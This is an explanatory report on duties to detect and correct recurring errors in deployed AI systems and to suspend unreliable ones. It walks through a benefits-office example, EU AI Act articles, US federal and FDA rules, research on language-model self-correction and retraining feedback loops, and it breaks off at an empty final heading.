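# Requiring deployed AI systems to correct recurring errors and to be suspended when they become unreliable

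## What is a self-correction duty for AI systems?

A self-correction duty is an obligation to detect and correct errors in an AI system already in use, verify that the corrections worked, and suspend the system if they did not. A statute could impose this duty, as could a contract between the system's seller and buyer. The duty begins after pre-release testing ends, on the assumption that some faults will appear only in real use.

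Software companies already fix bugs without being legally required to. A self-correction duty would require them to look for errors instead of waiting for complaints, show that repairs worked, and stop the system when repairs fail. The main real cases so far involve robotaxis, or driverless taxis, which repeated some errors and faced restrictions between 2023 and 2026.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI tool to decide 10,000 claims a week. The office can accept an error rate of 1% but not 2%. The software company behind the tool is the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Each week, staff carry out a random audit by checking 500 of the decisions, chosen at random so that the error rate among them estimates the rate among all 10,000. If the office switches the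 tool off, it needs a fallback, which is another way to decide the claims, such as having staff do it or using the older program that the tool replaced.

Legislators distinguish providers from deployers in much the same way. Under Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a provider is whoever places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, even if someone else developed it, and a deployer is whoever uses the system in professional or commercial work. The distinction matters because the deployer usually sees the errors, while often only the provider can change the model. A duty on just one of them could therefore fall on an organisation that cannot fix the errors or may never see them.

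### The six steps

Suppose the tool counts wages twice for people who changed employer in the middle of a month, and so turns down claims that it should grant. The duty would then run like this:

1. Detect. Claimants who lose money will complain or appeal, and staff will override decisions that look wrong. People rarely complain about an error in their own favour, so for those the office depends on the random audit.
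2. Find the cause. The fault may not sit in the model at all. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the result is a wrong action although no component seems to have failed on its own.
3. Correct. The provider might retrain the model, rewrite a rule, or narrow the range of claims that the tool may decide. If the error arrived with an update, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, a return to the earlier version, though this also brings back any faults that the update had removed.
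4. Verify. The double counting has to have stopped on new claims, and not only on the ones that revealed it. The fix must also not have caused errors somewhere else.
5. Suspend if correction fails. The office stops using the tool, either for every claim or only for people who changed jobs, and moves the work to the fallback. The measured level of error or risk at which it must do so is the suspension threshold.
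6. Reinstate. The tool goes back to work, usually after evidence of a fix. With no rule for this step, a suspension could drag on indefinitely, or end simply because the backlog had become embarrassing.

If an error could do grave harm, it makes sense to suspend the system first and look for the cause afterwards. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools on their own, Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks. They recommend extra logging for the lowest risks, a pause or a request for human confirmation for higher ones, and blocking the action or isolating the system for the most severe.

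Much of this is ordinary engineering practice. Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), in which they record each failure, look for its cause, make a repair and compare the failure records from before and after. A self-correction duty would forbid a company from dropping this process or keeping a system running after the third failed repair, both of which it can do when the process is voluntary.

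Comparing errors before and after a repair requires a denominator as well as a count. Pan and colleagues reanalysed disengagement reports from four companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by total disengagements would have given a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. For the benefits office, the denominator is the number of claims from people who changed jobs in mid-month. If fewer of them apply in the month after the repair, the number of wrong refusals will drop even if the repair did nothing.

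### Three things that "self-correction" can mean

A self-correction duty requires a company or a public body to correct an AI system's errors. The name may suggest that the system does the correcting, but only a person or an organisation can owe an obligation. Researchers mostly use the term "self-correction" in other ways.

In work on language models, self-correction usually means that a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses "intrinsic" only for revision without outside feedback, as distinct from revision guided by search results, the output of executed code, people or other models. Improvement with outside help does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which presents the CorrectBench tests, adds a category for models trained specifically to correct themselves. All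 of these methods can repair the current answer. If the benefits tool rereads its draft decision and detects the doubled wage, that claimant gets the right result, but the tool is unchanged and may miss the same mistake on the next claim.

The word can also describe a system that updates itself, so that the change lasts. Researchers call such systems self-evolving agents. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts the work on them by what the agent changes:

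- its parameters, the numbers that training sets
- its memory of past experience
- the tools it uses
- its workflow, the order in which it does things

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the safety of these systems. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act already allows for them by defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

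Auto-correction is correction that a system carries out without a person approving each change. It includes both a model revising its answer and a system updating itself. Auto-correction might help a company meet its duty, but it cannot replace the later steps. Pan and colleagues treat every self-update that a system keeps as a repair with its own version number, which engineers must retest and monitor. They also call for independent verification and human confirmation of consequential updates. That seems right from the deployer's side. If a benefits office's tool changes overnight, the office's old test results are for a different system, whether an engineer or the tool made the change.

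The remaining meaning, a company repairing its product, is the closest to the duty. The usual legal term is "corrective action". If a high-risk system does not conform to the AI Act, Article 20 requires its provider to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. This obligation starts on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to *Article 20* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the text.

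Some texts use "self-correction" for a trait of AI and attach no duty to it. A bill by the deputy Diego Giuliano in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, the *Marco Regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial*, defines artificial intelligence as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, especially skills such as reasoning, creativity, learning and *autocorrección* (self-correction). The bill would require some systems to have channels for reporting deviations from their purpose, but no article obliges anyone to correct a recurring error. Another bill in the same chamber, the *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, on civil liability for harm from AI, comes much closer to the duty under other names. Providers would have to monitor their systems after release and take corrective measures, and deployers would have to suspend use when they detect risks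 to people's safety or rights.

Searches in English and Spanish found no enacted law that calls such a duty "self-correction", but one may exist. Some enacted laws do contain parts of the duty. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires immediate measures, which can include suspension, against certain risks.

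### Why software that passed its tests can fail in use

A self-correction duty is needed because even good testing before release is not enough. A test result holds only for the conditions of the test. Reliability, in the engineering sense, is how consistently a system does its task acceptably under stated conditions over a stated period. A claim about reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions, and evidence. Pan and colleagues add that the evidence stays valid only while those conditions remain materially the same.

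Failure needs a careful definition. If the benefits tool cannot interpret a claim and passes it to staff, Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour. An office that counted it as a failure would give its provider a reason to make the tool guess. But a tool that passed every claim to staff would have a perfect record and be useless, so the office would also want to track how often this happens.

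One way conditions change is through drift, a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to correct answers, that can make a system less accurate. For example, when a large local employer closes, the office receives claims of a kind that was rare when the provider tested the tool. Drift also occurs when the legislature changes the income limit, since some claims then have different right answers even though the claims may look the same as before. This second kind of drift is harder to notice because the office sees nothing unusual in the claims it receives.

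Updates to a model or the systems around it can also cause problems. Pan and colleagues name a revised document collection and a changed data format in a connected tool among the changes that can undermine an otherwise capable model. They want engineers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. Repairs are changes too, so verification has to cover whatever else a repair affects as well as the error that prompted it.

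Offices may also put a tool to new uses. An office that bought it for housing claims may start using it for disability claims because the forms look alike. The software hasn't changed, but the test results don't show how it handles the new claims.

Rare conditions can cause failures even when nothing has changed, because the tests happened not to include them. Random testing may seldom reach the conditions that carry most of the risk, so Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating some tests there, for example by injecting errors into the data or making a connected tool fail. The office's random audit likewise gives a fair picture of common claims but can easily go months without picking up a type that arrives twice a year.

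### One error, a recurring error and a general fall in reliability

These call for different responses, and a duty that ran them together would either stop systems over trifles or leave serious faults in place.

A single error is one wrong output with no sign yet of a pattern. The office corrects the decision, pays the claimant and keeps a record. Stopping the tool for every such error would mean never using it, since the office has already accepted that some decisions will be wrong. However, a single catastrophic error can justify an immediate stop. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and they note that most AI agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic.

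A recurring error is a failure that happens again under similar conditions, which suggests a common cause. At first, it is often hard to distinguish from an isolated error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite, an airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The case does not establish whether the chatbot gave other customers the same answer, and the airline would have had to check other conversations to find out. Once the pattern is clear, correcting decisions one at a time is no longer enough. The office has to find the cause of the doubled wages, have the provider remove it, and review earlier claims from people who changed jobs. In the meantime, it may be enough to suspend the tool only for claims from people who changed jobs and have staff decide them.

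In a general fall in reliability, the tool gets worse across many kinds of claim, and the errors have no obvious condition in common. The cause could be drift, an update, or several small faults at once. The office has no particular group of claims to hand to staff and, at the start, nothing definite to repair. Suspending the whole system becomes a serious option in this case, and the office's limits of 1% and 2% apply most directly here.

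Those limits can miss a recurring error. If few claimants change jobs mid-month, the tool could get nearly all of their claims wrong while its overall error rate stayed within the acceptable 1%.

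## What does existing law require when a deployed system keeps failing?

Several articles of the European Union's AI Act together already impose most of a self-correction duty. Providers must monitor and correct their systems, deployers must suspend a system that presents a risk, and regulators can order a repair or a recall if the companies do nothing. Most of these obligations cover only "high-risk" systems and have not taken effect yet. In the United States, federal agencies must be ready to stop using AI that performs badly, and makers of medical devices have had to trace and remove recurring faults since the 1990s. None of these rules sets a general error rate at which a system has to stop.

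### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, so it covers the benefits office's tool. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device.

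Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 gave both groups more time, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). The main obligations for stand-alone systems such as the benefits tool now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators delayed the obligations because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

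The delay covers Articles 14, 15, 20 and 26, but Articles 72, 73 and 79 have applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 72 and 73 have little effect for now because they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Article 79 covers AI systems of any kind, but a regulator can order a correction under it only after finding a breach of the Act. The accuracy requirements do not yet apply, so a regulator cannot order a correction to a benefits tool for breaching them.

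Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before its group's start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The preamble extends this grace period to later copies of the same model if the design stays the same.

The grace period in Article 111 could discourage repairs. If a private insurer's pricing tool keeps making the same mistake, a provider that redesigns the tool to remove it loses the grace period and must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. A small patch would probably not count as a significant change in design, but Article 111 does not specify how large a change must be to count.

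Article 2 exempts vehicles and certain other products from almost all of the Act, including the articles on correction and suspension. Robotaxis therefore fall under vehicle law, which in the United States includes California's permit rules and federal recalls.

### What triggers each article, and how fast someone must act

In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, seven articles matter most once a system is in use:

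| Article | Trigger | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14: ability to stop the system | None, as this is a design requirement | Provider | Before release |
| 15: accuracy and feedback loops | None, as this is a design requirement | Provider | Before release, for performance throughout the system's life |
| 20: corrective action | The provider has reason to think the system breaches the Act | Provider | Immediately |
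| 26: monitoring and suspension | The deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk | Deployer | Must give notice "without undue delay"; no separate limit for suspending |
| 72: post-market monitoring | The system is on the market or in service | Provider | Throughout the system's life |
| 73: incident reports | A serious incident | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
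| 79: regulators' powers | The regulator has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, and then finds a breach | Regulator, then the company it orders to act | The company gets 15 working days at most |

### The provider's duty to find and correct errors

Article 20 applies to breaches of the Act, and an error is not automatically a breach. For Article 20 to cover the benefits tool's doubled wages, someone would have to link that error to one of the Act's requirements. The European Commission's consolidated text labels amended passages and has no such label on Article 20, so the July changes did not change its wording.

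Article 15 is the most likely candidate. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the provider declares 99% and the office's audits show 98%, the office has a good argument that the system no longer conforms. The argument is much weaker if the tool gets nearly every mid-month job change wrong but still reaches 99% overall. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate".

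Lawyers may also disagree about what Article 15 requires. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in its provisions on robustness. They interpret these provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. Drift could be such a disruption, although Article 15 does not mention it.

Article 15 is more specific about systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if the benefits tool learned from its own past decisions, its wrong refusals would serve as examples of correct ones, making similar errors more likely.

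Once Article 20 applies, the provider must use whichever of the article's remedies is "appropriate". The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching new customers, while recall includes taking it out of service where it is already in use. If the provider of the benefits tool only withdrew it, the tool would still decide 10,000 claims a week.

Article 72 covers detection by requiring providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, following a written plan. Recital 155, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, lists timely corrective action as one purpose of this monitoring and systems that continue to learn as a particular reason for it. Article 72 does not require random audits or any other particular method. The data "may" come from deployers, but a provider that only waited for complaints would struggle to argue that it was collecting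 data actively.

The original Act would have given every provider the same template for its monitoring plan. Under the July amendments, the Commission need only publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the obligations for stand-alone systems begin. The legislators reasonably wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations, but two providers of benefits tools may count errors in ways that a regulator cannot compare.

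Serious incidents bring firm deadlines. Article 3 defines them as incidents or malfunctions that lead to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

It is unclear whether wrongly refusing someone a benefit would qualify. The case would be clearer if the refusals mainly affected one ethnic group, since EU law protects people against discrimination.

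After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. An overnight rollback could therefore be unlawful if it destroyed evidence of what went wrong. The rule need not delay a repair much, because the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

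### The deployer's duty to suspend

Article 26 is the only provision of the Act that directly requires a deployer to stop using a system because of a risk. If the benefits office has reason to think using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform both the regulator and the provider or distributor. It does not have to prove a breach of the Act, wait for an order, or give the provider time to try a repair first.

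Whether Article 26 applies depends on what counts as a risk. Article 79 uses the definition in general product law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, but limits it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under that regulation, a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose. Wrongly refusing income support could plausibly meet this test. Overpaying claimants by the same amount probably would not, because the loss falls on the public budget, so a tool could waste a lot of money without triggering Article 26.

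Article 14 requires the provider to give the office a way to stop the tool, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a benefits tool, that presumably means moving unfinished claims to staff instead of leaving them in a frozen queue. The office must also assign oversight of the tool to people with the competence and authority to do it. Neither article specifies when those people should stop the tool or when they may turn it back on.

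The office may also need old records to work out how long an error has lasted. Article 26 requires it to keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for rare errors, because if a certain kind of claim arrives twice a year, six months of logs may contain only one example.

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations. Most offices would therefore be wise to send the error back to the company that made the tool rather than fix it themselves.

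### What regulators can do if nobody acts

A national regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority, can act under Article 79 if it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk. It first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, with no deadline for doing so. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period. This period is at most 15 working days, or less if the EU law for that product sets a shorter limit. The company must correct every affected system that it has made available in the EU.

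If the company does too little, the regulator must restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and regulators elsewhere must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

Fifteen working days is plenty of time to roll back an update, but it may be far too little to retrain a model and verify the result. The limit may push companies to disable a system first and repair it later, which is sensible if the system is dangerous.

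Even if a high-risk system complies with the Act, Article 82 requires the regulator to make the company remove any risk the system still presents. This matters for errors that the writers of the standards did not foresee. The article sets no fixed deadline.

The July amendments moved some of this work to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists stronger central enforcement among the main changes. With some exceptions, the AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. If the company that provided the benefits tool had also built the language model inside it, the AI Office would supervise the tool.

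The AI Office's new powers could support something close to a self-correction duty. The office can make a company's promises legally binding. For example, a provider under investigation might offer to audit its system monthly and disable it if its error rate exceeds a set limit. If the company breaks its promise, the office can reopen the case. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day that a company fails to make a correction the office has ordered.

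### US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, applies its rules to the agencies that deploy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide applications for critical federal benefits is high-impact. When high-impact AI is "not performing at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies with the memorandum.

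Agencies must test a system before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone not involved in developing the system must review. They must then keep monitoring it. OMB wants this monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its context or its data, which would include drift. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that limits significant harm. People adversely affected must have access to human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.

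An agency that does not follow these practices must "safely discontinue use" of the AI. This duty to suspend depends on a missing safeguard, not a measured error rate. A tool that has complete paperwork but makes too many mistakes would fall only under the vaguer requirement to have a plan for stopping it.

The practices do not bind intelligence agencies or, with some conditions, small and short pilot programmes. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A benefits agency might use such a waiver if it had dismissed the staff who decided claims by hand and could no longer pay people without the tool.

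The memorandum does not directly require anything of providers. OMB suggests that agencies consider contract terms that prioritize continuous improvement and performance monitoring. Without such terms, an agency could stop using a faulty tool but still have no right to make the provider fix it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed its compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring protocols still in progress and no completed independent review.

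Other agencies exempted systems from the requirements by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Those decisions may have been correct, since decisions about people's rights are not necessarily based on a general office assistant. But when the duty to suspend a system depends on its category, an organisation can avoid that duty by reclassifying the system. Article 80 of the EU Act addresses this problem by letting regulators re-examine a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Providers face fines if they misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

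### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much older rules on recurring faults, which cover AI software that counts as a medical device. Device makers must take corrective and preventive action (CAPA). The previous regulation, 21 CFR 820.100, required them to use statistical methods where necessary to detect recurring quality problems. In February 2026 the FDA replaced it with a regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485. Under the standard, a maker must find the cause of a fault, act to keep it from recurring, check that the repair does not make the device less safe, and review whether the repair worked. Article 20 of the AI Act does not explicitly require this last step.

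Even when a malfunction hurts nobody, a medical device maker must report it to the FDA, normally within 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A maker that repairs or removes devices to reduce a health risk must generally report this within 10 working days. If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell users to stop using it.

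A significant change to an AI device ordinarily requires a new FDA review, which makes frequent updates difficult. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews in advance. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

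For example, the maker of a tool that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test. Such a plan speeds up expected corrections, but correcting an unexpected error may still require a full review, and recurring errors are often unexpected.

Similarly, under the EU Act, a change that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) does not count as a substantial modification. The provider must describe such changes in its technical documentation.

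### State laws in the US and national laws in Asia

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure from companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and neither would apply to a benefits office. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law contains a general duty to correct or suspend a model after a report. However, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer whose framework promised to suspend a failing model could be fined for not doing so.

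Vietnam's law goes further by requiring that a system be fixed, suspended or recalled after a serious incident. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to manage the risks of high-impact AI and put people in charge of overseeing it. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. As under the EU Act, the ministry can issue such an order only if the law has been broken, and a pattern of errors may not count as a breach.

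China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it. An earlier draft would have given providers three months to prevent prohibited content from appearing again, but the final rules have no such deadline. The duty also concerns illegal content, so it might not apply to a chatbot that gave people the wrong date for a benefits application.

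### No number for unreliability, and no definition of recurrence

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, OMB requires an "appropriate" level of performance, and the test in EU product law is what is "reasonable and acceptable". SB 53 does contain numbers, but they define a catastrophe, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, not how often a system may be wrong.

Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to setting a suspension threshold. Before release, providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose in advance, but no article requires anyone to suspend a system that later fails to meet them. The benefits office's limits of 1% and 2% would have to come from its contract or its own policy.

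Leaving out a general limit on error rates is defensible, since the same rate could be very good for sorting letters and terrible for reading cancer scans. But without one, two offices could get identical audit results from the same tool and reach opposite conclusions, and a provider could dispute every suspension.

Recurrence gets even less attention. The FDA's rules are partly meant to prevent it, but they do not specify how many failures make a pattern or how similar the failures must be. The AI Act does not define it either, although the July amendments introduced a related idea in a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies only from 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems for which such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and whose provider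 lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse. A provider of a general image generator must therefore fix this kind of failure or keep the system off the market. The preamble describes possible safeguards in detail but does not specify how often an output must reappear to count as reproducible.

Under the AI Act, the repetition of an ordinary error has no legal effect by itself. If the benefits tool refuses a thousand claims because of the same doubled-wage error, the refusals are evidence that the tool is inaccurate or presents a risk, but someone still has to make that case.

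## Can an AI system correct its own errors?

AI systems can correct some of their own errors, most reliably when something outside the model shows that an answer is wrong. A tool can recheck a single answer, a program can retrain the model on new data, or engineers and AI agents can repair a particular fault. Any of these can introduce new errors or hide the old one, so a duty to self-correct has to include verifying the correction.

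### A model checking its own answer

Early results were discouraging. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing success with feedback from prompted models, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction.

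Other researchers tried to train models to correct their own answers. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, credits such training with producing self-correction but notes that this work did not explain what drives it.

More recent tests show that the task matters a great deal. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* had five models answer questions and then reconsider their answers with no new information. Some of the questions were logic puzzles known as SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a whole formula comes out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and the second look removed about 66% of the errors on average. Results on other tasks were weaker, partly because models also changed right answers to wrong ones:

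| Model and task | Wrong answers made right (% of all questions) | Right answers made wrong (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT puzzles | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT puzzles | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert-level exam questions | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level exam questions | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.75 | 13.25 |

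In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have done slightly better by keeping its first answers. These are no longer the strongest models, and newer ones may revise more selectively. But a stronger model also gets more answers right the first time, which leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

At an error rate of 2%, the benefits tool gets 200 claims wrong each week and 9,800 right. A second look that fixed half of the wrong decisions would help 100 claimants, but if it also reversed just over 1% of the right decisions, that would cancel the gain.

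Models struggle to correct their own errors partly because they treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer and compared how often the model reached the right result. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, success was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models were evidently able to correct such errors but were not using that ability. Tsui attributes the problem to training data that contains almost no examples of mistakes being corrected. Fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples reduced the gap by 76%.

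However, Tsui had inserted those errors. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of mistakes of the kind they really make when these were presented as someone else's. Real mistakes may often occur because the model lacks knowledge that it cannot gain by rereading.

Other experiments were more encouraging. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training could recover from errors that researchers introduced into their reasoning. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions became much better at it and also corrected more errors while still working on a problem.

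Detecting an error and correcting it are separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and corrected 27%, while a Claude model detected only 10% but corrected 29%, apparently by solving the problem again without recognising the error. The benefits office therefore should not rely on the tool's own log of the mistakes it caught, because the log could be nearly empty either because the tool rarely makes errors or because it rarely detects them.

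### Why an outside check changes the outcome

When a model rereads its answer, it has the same information and misconceptions as before. An outside check can add information. Software tests show whether a program produces the right output, and a database lookup can show that a wage figure is wrong. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It does not depend on the model's judgement, so it rejects invalid proofs no matter how many the model submits. However, it does not check whether the model proved the statement that people cared about.

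*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* found that performance improved when models criticised their own answers, and improved more consistently when the correction drew on outside sources.

The check also has to be able to reveal the error. If the benefits tool has listed the same wages twice, adding up the list again will seem to confirm the total, but comparing the total with the tax authority's records will probably expose the mistake.

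A second AI model is a weaker outside check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as judges of answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. This is a good reason to have a different model check the answers, but two models may still miss the same errors, especially if they were trained on similar data. Comparing the decision with correct records, where they exist, is safer.

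### Automatic retraining on new data

A model that corrects one answer remains the same model. Retraining changes how it handles later cases, and a company can automate the process:

1. The tool decides claims, and the office stores each claim with its outcome.
2. A program turns these records into training examples, treating the recorded outcome as the right answer.
3. The program trains a new version of the model.
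4. It tests the new version on records that it kept out of training, and installs the version if it scores better than the old one.
5. The new version decides the next claims, which become the next set of records.

Retraining works well when the outcomes it uses come from somewhere other than the AI system. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its average accuracy was 83.0% without retraining and 85.9% with retraining every half year. Retraining every quarter brought no further gain, with an average accuracy of 85.7%.

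The tool can reinforce its own errors if it is trained on its past decisions as though they were all correct. Suppose 40 claims a week come from people who changed jobs mid-month, and the tool wrongly refuses 36 of them because it counts wages twice. The random audit covers one claim in 20, so staff will find and correct about two of these errors. Unless the other claimants appeal, about 34 wrong refusals will be recorded as correct, and the next version will learn to refuse such claims.

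The test in step 4 makes this worse because its examples come from the same records. A new version that had stopped counting wages twice would not match those records, so it would get a lower score and the program might reject the correction.

Retraining of this kind can also look successful because it makes a model more useful overall, even as it amplifies the model's biases. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied this possibility in image classification, visual role-labelling and language modelling, using models whose past outputs become part of their later training data. The amplification stayed within bounds when the model was consistently calibrated, which roughly means that its outputs kept the proportions found in the data. In contrast, if 60% of a certain type of claim deserve refusal, a tool that always picks the likelier answer will refuse all of them, and the next training set will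 record them all as deserving refusal.

Filtering out bad answers before retraining helps only with errors that the filter can detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a system in which 10.3% of answers contained errors that an automatic checker could detect and 33.4% contained errors that it could not. Training on corrections of the detectable errors also removed some of the undetectable ones, because the model generalised from the corrections, but the error rate still levelled off at 24.9%. When a system instead trains on its own accepted answers, the errors that the checker missed are included as examples of correct work.

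Outcomes can mislead even when they are real events, because people act on a model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, and the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, so the model appears in the data to have exaggerated the risk. If a program then retrained the model on that data, the new version could rate similar patients as safe, and doctors might stop treating them early. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

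*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines the reverse case, in which models keep their measured accuracy while their use does harm. For example, if doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. Similarly, when a claimant at the benefits office gives up after a wrong refusal, the record looks the same as one for a correct refusal.

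The office could break the loop by having its staff decide the 500 audited claims before they see the tool's decisions. The provider would then have right answers that do not depend on the tool. These would be most useful as the test in step 4, even if there were too few to train on. When a regulator approves a plan for changes in advance, as the FDA can for medical devices, the plan could specify where the right answers must come from.

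### Repair by developers and AI agents

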